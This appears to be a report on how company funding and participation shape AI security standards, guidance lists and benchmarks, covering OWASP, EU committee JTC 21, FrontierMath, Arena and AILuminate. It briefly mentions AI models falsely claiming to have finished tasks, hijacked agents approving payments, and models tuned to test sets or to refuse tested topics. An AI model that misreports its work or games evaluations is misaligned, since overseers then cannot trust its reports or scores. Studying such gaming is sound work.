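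The Linux Foundation can give other companies a fair chance to change TRACE from now on, but they will start with a text that already defines what counts as evidence. AMD and Intel compete, so each had reason to reject a design that only the other's chips could support, but neither had much reason to ask whether ordinary logs would be enough for customers.

### Public drafts and unnamed products

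OWASP and CoSAI both draft on GitHub, which records every change and the account that made it. If someone weakened a recommendation from "must" to "should", anyone could find the edit and ask why. A sponsor may not try such an edit if a competitor is likely to notice.

A public record of edits is less useful when people settle the wording elsewhere. The volunteers who write OWASP's AI Exchange, for example, use a closed Slack group, so the public may see a new sentence without the argument behind it. GitHub accounts also don't have to show who employs their owners. ISO's committees record how they handled each comment from a national body, which can explain more than a list of edits, but they keep those records confidential. Ideally, a standards body would publish each comment, the commenter's employer and the reason it accepted or rejected the comment.

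Under the ISO and IEC drafting rules, authors are to avoid favouritism by describing a product, wherever possible, instead of using its trade name. If a standard has to mention a trade name, for example because only one suitable product exists, it must state that the mention is not an endorsement.

A company can promote its product without naming it by describing it closely. "Use software that inspects every message before it reaches the model" names no vendor, but it tells the customer to buy a prompt filter. "Make sure that a hijacked agent cannot approve a payment above €1,000" would let the customer choose between a filter, a permission limit and a human check, although the filter alone would probably not be enough. Guidance that states a required result is therefore harder to slant than guidance that describes a tool, but it gives less help to a reader who does not know where to start.

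Such rules also leave companies free to use a neutral text in their advertising. OWASP had this problem with its Benchmark, a set of test programs for measuring how well security tools find flaws. Community members complained about one vendor's marketing around the Benchmark and about the project's neutrality. OWASP (2016) reported that several board members had met the project's leaders and the vendor in October to express "deep concern", and that the board had discussed the matter for two hours in November and begun a plan of action. Although the tests were public throughout, a vendor could still make a score look like OWASP's approval.

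### OWASP's directory of security products

The OWASP GenAI Security Project also publishes a directory of products that protect AI systems. Its *AI Security Landscape* describes the directory as a community resource and "not a comprehensive list or an endorsement". It includes both commercial and free, open-source tools. Customers who have read the risk list can use the directory to find products to consider.

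Vendors submit their own entries. According to the submission form, *OWASP LLM Top 10 Solutions Landscape Submission*, the OWASP GenAI Security Project reviews submissions for accuracy and rejects descriptions that mention competing products. The ban on mentioning competitors keeps vendors from attacking one another in the directory, but the accuracy review does not mean that anyone has tested the products. NeuralTrust, one of the sponsors that joined in March, has an entry for a "Generative Application Firewall" that applies security policies to agents and detects threats as they occur. A reviewer can easily confirm that the product exists and has these functions, but would need a laboratory to find out how many attacks it stops.

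An earlier version, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, labelled products with numbers from the risk list. Cisco's entry had five, including the numbers for prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. The project's *Solutions Reference Guide (Q2–Q3 2025)* also matched risks to products, and the project called it "vendor-agnostic". That description is fair if every vendor can apply on the same terms. But the labels also give vendors a reason to care about what is on the risk list, because if the volunteers removed a risk, every product labelled with it would lose a selling point.

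Zscaler, CrowdStrike, F5, Check Point and SentinelOne each bought a company that had sponsored the project. F5, which bought Calypso AI, was also among the new sponsors in March. Under the current terms, a sponsor that changes owner has to pay the fee for a company of the new owner's size, and its sponsorship level can't go down. So the project can earn more when a large company buys one of its sponsors.

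This is an ordinary way to charge large companies more than small ones. It also doesn't show that the project helped sponsors find buyers. Large security companies were looking for AI products, and the sponsors included many of the start-ups that made them. But the project cites the acquisitions as a success, so it has a reason to be pleased when its sponsors do well, and its volunteers decide which products enter the directory.

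OWASP could test whether sponsorship helps applicants to its directory by publishing how many sponsors and non-sponsors applied, how many of each it accepted and how long each group waited. If sponsors did no better, that would be much stronger evidence of impartiality than the disclaimer. OWASP could also have the directory run by people who have no part in writing the risk lists or finding sponsors.

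### A consortium that a vendor announced

Trust3 AI's press release *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (August 2026) introduced the AITSC as "an independent, peer-governed standards initiative" for companies that use AI. Trust3 AI sells software for governing and securing AI.

Enterprise DNA (2026), an AI consultancy that summarised the release, listed Ulf Mattsson, Lori Higham and Maggie Amato as founders. Two of them had ties to the vendor, Trust3 AI. In June 2025, the company announced that Mattsson was joining its advisory board (Trust3 AI, 2025). CIO Influence's *Cybersecurity Leader Maggie Amato Joins Trust3 AI as Advisory CISO* reported that Amato would advise the company as a chief information security officer and help guide the development of its AI platform.

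Enterprise DNA mentioned Mattsson's work at Protegrity and Amato's at Salesforce and Dell, but not their positions at Trust3 AI. RTInsights' *Real-time Analytics News for the Week Ending August 15* repeated the claim that the consortium was independent and "practitioner-led". A reader of either article would have had no reason to look for a connection.

The consortium's design includes a serious check on vendors. It plans to admit no more than 50 members, all executives responsible for security, technology, privacy or similar work in their own organisations. Members are meant to write model designs, controls and advice for company boards. Buyers of security products will probably notice if a proposed control costs too much or solves a problem they do not have. Mattsson and Amato also have long careers in security, and an advisory post does not prove that Trust3 AI directs what they write.

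But members are supposed to tell each other in confidence about incidents and how well vendors' products perform. If the founders still advise Trust3 AI, they could learn which rival products had failed and why. Confidentiality would make members more willing to speak but make it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone misused the information. To support its claim to independence, the consortium could publish its funding, its founders' paid positions and its rules for keeping vendors' advisers out of discussions about competitors.

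### What rivals notice and what they let pass

Industry bodies can reasonably defend taking company money. OWASP's AI guides are free, but producing them takes money, and its GenAI Security Project says it gets only limited resources from the OWASP Foundation. When OWASP began its sponsorship programme in November 2024, it counted more than 500 experts in the project and over 110 companies supporting it. A body that excluded company employees would also lose much of its expertise.

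The bodies can also point out that their many sponsors compete with one another, which should keep any one company from getting its own product written into the text.

This works well when one seller's gain is another's loss. Suppose ten companies sell protection for AI agents, and one proposes a control that only its own product can meet. The control would move €9 million a year in sales to that company, €1 million from each of the other nine, so all nine have good reason to read the draft carefully and object.

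Now suppose the draft tells every customer to buy an extra monitoring tool that adds little safety, and all ten companies sell one. If 1,000 customers each spend €10,000 a year, the sellers share €10 million, or €1 million each. They have as much money at stake as before, but this time none of them wants to object. A single customer would probably have to spend more than €10,000 on an engineer's time to follow the drafting and oppose the requirement, so each customer is better off buying the tool.

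Similarly, the steel companies in *Allied Tube* competed with one another to sell steel conduit but cooperated against plastic. Indian Head could challenge them because it had its own product, millions of dollars in lost profits and the means to sue. Customers who each overpay slightly for an unnecessary control have no such company to challenge it for them.

A body therefore needs members who would be harmed by a bad rule. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, has long used the benchmark that no single interest group, such as producers or users, should make up more than a third of the committee that approves a safety standard. This limit counts ten competing vendors as one group, whereas a limit of one vote per company would still give them ten votes.

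It works only if the users are really independent of the producers and have enough time to read the drafts. A body could use part of its sponsorship income to pay for that time. Sponsors would then be funding some of their own critics, so the body would have to choose them without consulting the sponsors.

| Rule | What it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors get no vote or editing rights in return for payment | Buying a vote or a change to the text | Choosing which topics to fund; sponsors' staff writing and voting as volunteers |
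| Declarations of interest | Hidden interests in the body's own contracts and, if published, in the text | Biased advice from people who declare their interest; volunteers whom the detailed procedure does not cover |
| Limits on votes or seats per company | Packing a meeting or committee | Several sellers voting together; supplying drafts and staff time |
| Antitrust policy | Agreements between competitors to exclude a rival | One company's employees voting the same way; controls that benefit every seller without any agreement |
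| Open licences | Withdrawing or locking up a published text | Control of the official version and its name; patents, unless contributors also waive or license them |
| Public drafts and comment records | Secret edits | Private discussions; the advantage of the first draft; changes that nobody has time to check |
| Ban on naming products | Open advertising in the text | Describing one product's features; product directories and vendors' own marketing |
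| Balance between producers, users and others | Sellers outvoting everyone else | Users who depend on a seller or lack the time to take part |

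## Who takes part in writing Europe's AI standards, and whether it matters

A limit on sellers' share of a committee works only if somebody knows who employs its members. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the EU AI Act. Under their code of conduct, participants who pass on what they heard in a meeting must not reveal who else took part or who employs those people. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on estimates, and the two main ones seem to contradict each other.

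### Counting the committee on LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory published the first estimate in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people whose profiles mentioned JTC 21. They added people whom others had clearly described as participants, and a few more from online profiles for talks and conferences.

They found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society groups. The other 29 probably included public officials and staff of standards bodies.

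Euronews (2025) and others reported that companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee. That figure adds companies (54) and consultancies (24) and divides by the total of 143, giving 54.5%. Companies alone made up 38%, so the majority depends on counting consultants as representing business. This is often reasonable, since companies are consultancies' main clients, but it would also include a consultant who advises hospitals or ministries.

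The sample also included fewer people from large American companies than the study's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", might suggest. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, about 13 people, worked for American firms. They made up 9% of the sample, the same share as civil society. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms. Most of those firms had only one person on the list, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. The head count supports the claim that business had a majority, but the claim that a few American firms dominate needs other evidence.

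Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 on the list, companies and consultancies would make up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of the other 57 came from business.

The researchers saw no reason to think that some kinds of expert were more likely than others to mention their membership online, but the sample could be skewed in either direction. A consultant has more to gain than a civil servant from advertising committee work on LinkedIn, because it can win clients. A large company, though, might tell its employees not to mention it.

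Some national standards bodies publish membership lists, which are firmer evidence because they do not depend on who uses LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society groups made up 4% of members in France and two of 89 in the United Kingdom. The Dutch committee included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations. These committees decide how their countries vote on JTC 21's drafts, so their membership may matter more than JTC 21's.

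### The committee's own questionnaire

JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, when trade unions and small-business representatives proposed it. On 14 March 2025, two months after the LinkedIn study came out, the group began surveying the experts about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

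The results are on an online platform that requires a personal login. The Commission's reply did not include the response rate or the number of people in each category. It also did not explain how this result fitted with the Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), in which officials wrote that industry "still represents the majority of participants". They had no official statistics then, and the question they were answering contained the figures from LinkedIn, so they may simply have accepted those figures.

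Both estimates could still describe the same committee, because a self-employed consultant could reasonably answer "independent" in a questionnaire. In the LinkedIn sample, 78 people, including 24 consultants, came from companies or consultancies, and 65 did not. If only seven of the consultants answered "independent", business would lose its majority, with 71 people against 72. If all 24 did, 62% of the sample would fall outside industry.

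Uneven response rates could have a similar effect. Suppose 110 of a committee's 200 experts work for companies or consultancies. If 30% of them and 50% of the other 90 answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness, there will be 33 replies from business and 45 from everyone else. The non-business experts would make up 58% of the replies but only 45% of the committee.

The task group could resolve much of this without identifying anyone by publishing how many experts received the questionnaire, how many answered and how it classified consultants.

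### What the alleged tactics rest on

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed people involved in standard-setting about how companies gain influence. Some gave their names, while others asked for anonymity so they could speak freely.

| Allegation | Named sources | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| One employer's staff support each other from several national delegations | Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC; Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, on the opportunity | An expert with long experience of AI standards |
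| Companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office | None | Unnamed insiders |
| Companies offer their internal policies as first drafts | Shrishak | None |
| Large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management | None | An expert active in both JTC 21 and the international committee |
| Large companies deliberately slow the European work | None | Some interviewees |

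A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each of them, and each body can appoint one of the company's employees to JTC 21. The anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands and expressing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier remembered an expert defending a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company.

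The European Commission has confirmed that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. If the person running a meeting judges consensus by how many countries agree, one company's opinion could therefore look like seven independent ones.

The formal votes are harder to influence in this way. Each national body settles its position in its own committee, and the rules require its delegates to follow that position. A company would have to persuade several national committees, whereas the steel companies in *Allied Tube* only had to fill one meeting. But national bodies vote on finished drafts, after the working groups have agreed most of the wording.

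Company employees can also gain influence by leading national delegations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three, including Ireland's. The leader cannot change a country's position but can choose how firmly to present it. One anonymous member of JTC 21 said a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object.

Microsoft also provided the room for a JTC 21 meeting in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission pointed out that national bodies take turns to host and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath. A free meeting room is weak evidence that a sponsor influenced a text, but a committee that wants to look independent could easily avoid the doubt by paying for its own.

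The allegation about consultants is the hardest to check. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent. This is a gap in the rules, but nobody has produced an example of a consultant who secretly spoke for a particular company. The Commission, which had previously used Ernst & Young to assess finished standards, confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

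Public documents give some support to Shrishak's point about first drafts. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were very similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of the ISO/IEC texts had a listed editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. An editor has to follow the working group's decisions, but the group usually discusses the editor's wording before anyone else's.

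### The case for industry experts, and who balances them

The European Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes detailed knowledge of AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. For example, an engineer who has built a logging system for an AI agent knows which records would help an investigator and which would be useless. A committee without such people could write a rule that no product can meet.

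This is a good reason to have company engineers on the committee, but not to keep their employers secret. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, with balanced membership, published affiliations and declarations of interest. The Commission objected that expert group members must declare they have no conflict of interest, so the same rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems. But a committee could require experts to disclose their interests without excluding them.

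The Commission said the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed before the membership and working documents could be published. That concern makes sense for drafts, since national bodies sell the finished standards, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales. The Commission had earlier also cited data protection, which is a more serious objection to publishing names, but JTC 21 could publish only the number of experts from each company.

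EU law recognises four organisations that represent groups with less money, and the EU helps fund their work. The table uses the European Commission's figures for their average annual grants. These grants cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
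| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but rarely joins technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

Other groups take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that far more experts on fundamental rights were involved than in other product safety work.

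SBS probably has the most influential post, because it leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the leader of such a group judges whether its members have reached consensus. SBS will probably resist a rule that only a company with a large legal department could follow. But many small businesses sell AI too, and they have as much reason as Microsoft to want requirements that are cheap to meet. SBS therefore does more to make the committee neutral between sellers than to make it independent of them.

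The organisations that represent consumers and workers provide that independence, but they have less money and no vote. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings while collecting everyone's comments was a full-time job. An unnamed expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. The Commission says its grants cover most of the four organisations' costs, but acknowledges that long projects, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills still limit what they can do.

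The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has proposed a permanent hub to help civil society groups take part. The hub could retain a few people who know the procedures, so an expert on disability or policing would not have to spend nine months learning them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had failed to make the writing of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable.

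The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she posed 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with the court rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law.

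In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely and check the results. But it argued that the rulings did not cover drafts, agendas and minutes, and said it had to refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The Commission also said it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. EU access rules cover only documents that an institution holds, so the public could not use them to get this information from the Commission. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for minutes in 2025, the Commission had made a similar argument, saying that the department responsible did not receive them directly. Yet the minutes are on the committee's platform, and five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to it.

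Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but said important questions about transparency remained. She pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

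The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later, her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

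The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration, but her decision does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, and she cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation. It would replace the regulation that now guarantees the four organisations a role (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal aims to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The Parliament and the Council could add a duty to publish the names of experts' employers. This would answer the objection that CEN and CENELEC's procedures are internal matters, because the EU would be making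 openness a condition of writing standards that support its laws.

### Separate workshops for the largest models

The largest AI models have no harmonised standards yet, and their developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent chairs led the drafting of the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Companies did not formally write the Code, so complaints about their influence concern their access to the people who did.

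Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But developers of general-purpose models also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21's.

There were practical reasons for separate workshops. The chairs needed to know what developers could do, and a developer may be more willing to explain how it tests a dangerous capability if its competitors and the public are not listening. But a developer could claim in such a meeting that a safeguard was impossible, and a scientist who knew otherwise would not be there to object. If the chairs had published a summary of each company's requests, other participants could have answered them.

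Corporate Europe Observatory made its criticism after the first draft of November 2024, well before the final Code appeared in July 2025. The criticism is therefore evidence of unequal access, but it cannot show what companies gained from that access. Researchers can study this more easily for the Code than for JTC 21's standards because the Commission published successive drafts. They could look for safeguards that weakened between drafts and compare the changes with companies' public statements. Without records of the workshops, though, they could not tell whether a company had persuaded the chairs or the chairs had changed their minds for another reason.

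### Tracing a change to the person who asked for it

Even a full list of JTC 21's members and their employers would show only who was present. An anonymous officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and no more than five write the standards. If that is typical, who employs those five matters more than whether business has 45% or 55% of the seats.

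No published study seems to trace changes in JTC 21's drafts to the people who proposed them. Researchers would need every draft, the comments on each one, the working group's response to each comment, and the names of each commenter's employer and clients. They could then record whether each comment would make a requirement stricter or weaker, and whether the group accepted it.

To measure influence by the share of comments accepted, researchers would have to compare similar comments. Suppose companies and civil society groups each submit 100 comments, and the working group accepts 90% of small corrections and 30% of substantive changes, whoever proposes them. If 80 of the companies' comments are small corrections, the working group will accept 78 of their 100. If only 20 of the civil society groups' comments are small corrections, it will accept 42. Companies would appear to have almost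 twice as much influence, even though the working group treated everyone equally.

A count of comments would also miss the advantage a company gains by shaping the first draft, because a company that likes the original wording has no need to comment on it. The researchers would therefore have to compare the first draft with the texts that companies and others offered beforehand. They would still need to judge whether the group accepted a company's proposal because of pressure or because it was better.

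CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules keep most of this material from outsiders. The two bodies could give a university team access on condition that it published only totals by type of employer. Results showing no advantage for companies would help the standards bodies more than another statement about inclusiveness would.

So far, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the most informative case. The anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use this international standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the editor of JTC 21's quality management project. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted the AI Act and changing the rest. The Commission also opposed the international standard, and JTC 21 wrote EN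 18286 instead.

If the companies wanted the international standard as it stood, they didn't get it, even though one of them employed the editor. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the work by more than a year. Companies may have gained from the delay, since late standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. But both sides kept the argument going, and only unnamed interviewees suggested that companies delayed the work on purpose.

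The same expert said that nobody in the international committee had challenged the ISO/IEC definition of risk until the question came up in JTC 21. It may have come up there because JTC 21 had more people who cared about fundamental rights, or because the AI Act has its own definition of risk, which JTC 21 had to follow and the international committee did not. Both explanations are plausible, and counting participants cannot show which is right.

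In both disputes, opponents of the international text could point to clear wording in the Act, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that ignored it. They would have less to rely on where the Act is vague. For example, it requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. JTC 21 could write a lenient procedure for deciding what is acceptable without contradicting the Act, and the Commission would find it harder to object. Researchers who gain access to the committee's records should therefore start with the drafts on risk management and bias, where a company could gain the most from a small change in wording.

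## What company funding does to independent research and testing

Even a well-balanced committee needs outside evidence. Its volunteers can rank an attack more reliably if someone has measured how often it succeeds. A standard that requires an AI agent to resist prompt injection is hard to apply until someone has built a set of test attacks and chosen a pass mark. If the companies being tested supplied all of this, they could pick attacks that their products already stop.

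In 2024 developers largely chose their own safety tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, published since 2018. Evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them. Outside groups such as Apollo Research and METR had tested some models before release, but other researchers could not confirm their results.

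An outside researcher can depend on a company for money, access or permission to publish. Suppose a university team wants to find out how often an AI purchasing agent pays fake invoices. The team may need a grant from the agent's supplier to run the tests, and it will need access to the agent and perhaps its logs. The supplier could end that access by closing the team's account. The contract may also let the supplier approve the article before it appears. A team can depend on the supplier in one of these ways but not another. The supplier could close the account of a team with a government grant, and a team that takes the supplier's money can have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

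### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, involved all three kinds of dependence. It does not test safety, but a company could pay for a safety test on the same terms.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was then setting aside. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

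Epoch asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's funding before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received an answer only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder, but did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems and who could see the solutions.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticized Epoch for not telling its contractors about the funding. According to the post, most of them had the impression that Epoch would keep the questions and answers fully private. Epoch accepted that it should have communicated better. Its contract explains why it kept quiet in public, but Epoch acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

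Epoch's staff said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But it could have used the solutions in other ways, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores. Its competitors did not have the material.

The 50 reserved problems provide a partial check. If a model solved 40% of the other problems but only 15% of equally hard reserved ones, Epoch would have good reason to suspect that the developer had prepared it for the test. A gap of a few points would mean little, because each reserved problem is worth two percentage points.

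Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish that information. It also lists donations of $70,000 or more on its website, so readers can see how much it relies on one donor, Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch, the grant-maker gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026.

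### Publishing the best of several scores

A company can also benefit from a test it did not pay for, if it can take the test privately and choose which result to release. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

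Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model at once. Between January and March 2025, Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27 such versions on the main site, and Google had ten. Academic laboratories had none. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

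This practice can inflate a score even if every version is equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and each test gives either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. A company that tests once gets 1,200 on average. If it tests two identical copies and publishes the better score, the published score is 1,190 only when both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is then 1,205 (0.25 × 1,190 + 0.75 × 1,210). With five copies, it rises to about 1,209.

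Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its better score benefits from that error. Arena's first response had stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases, but the company still chooses that version after seeing the scores. The programmer Simon Willison thought this response skipped over the paper's point.

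Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear with new votes. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning slightly under 52% of contests. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena also objected that the simulation's results depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked.

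The real experiment suggests something in between. With the margins of error that Cohere's copies had, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high until fresh votes corrected the score. If the versions differed, the company would gain more points and keep some of them after the fresh votes. Arena considers testing several versions useful because it helps companies find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes on Arena may not be the best for other work.

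The two sides also argued about who received Arena's data, which developers can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. Arena accused them of understating the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. Yet the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Cohere competes with the companies that Singh and colleagues criticised, and they disclose in the paper that several of them had submitted models to the site. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Other researchers can weigh Cohere's interest against the data, but they could not have found the 27 Meta versions from the public leaderboard.

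In May 2025, LMArena (now Arena) began marking a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stayed until there were 2,000 new votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. This should remove most of the inflation caused by chance. But companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted every score published. The 2025 policy promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, while the 2026 policy promises only "portions" of the data.

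Arena now has a stronger reason to keep developers happy, because some of them are its customers. The company, then called LMArena, launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025. Its customers have included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June 2026 the service was reportedly earning $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

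The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that Arena raised another $200 million in October and called itself a neutral third party. Arena also added a ranking of how well models behave, including whether they falsely claim to have finished a task. Because the main leaderboard relies on public votes, Arena can't easily sell places on it directly. However, Arena sets the rules on private testing for companies that pay it, much as an auditor judges the company that hired it.

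### How MLCommons grades chatbots

MLCommons, a non-profit with company and university members, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. It keeps half of the test questions secret. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), whose first author works for NVIDIA, reports that a working group open to anyone made the design decisions by consensus. One of the three chairs works for Google and the other two work for universities. Staff from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also taken part, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

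The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. For each category, MLCommons sends the chatbot 1,000 official prompts in each language. Several AI models trained for the task judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the judgements.

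MLCommons then compares the chatbot with a reference system based on some of the safest small open models. The table uses the grading scale from MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* and a hypothetical rate of harmful answers for the reference system of 2%, or 240 of the 12,000 prompts.

| Grade | Harmful answers | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |
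| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

A buyer can use the grade to compare chatbots, but a chatbot with 360 harmful answers would still be "Good" in this example. A standards committee that adopted the grade as a pass mark would accept whatever level of safety the reference models had reached. The benchmark also doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could be "Excellent".

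Developers can practise on a separate public set of 12,000 prompts. MLCommons does not release the official prompts or the models that evaluate the answers, and it withholds those models' training data even from its own members. It forbids developers to tune a chatbot to simply refuse to discuss the tested topics, and it can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules. The main weakness is that MLCommons sometimes has to send the hidden prompts to a developer's own servers, where the developer could record them.

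Asked about conflicts of interest, MLCommons points to its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside suppliers to write prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'". That is not very reassuring, since a company about to launch a model may care more about short-term publicity. The secret prompts are better protection, but they do not limit the influence of company staff on which hazards the benchmark covers or how it defines a harmful answer. Sponsors could also choose to have their systems included in the first published results.

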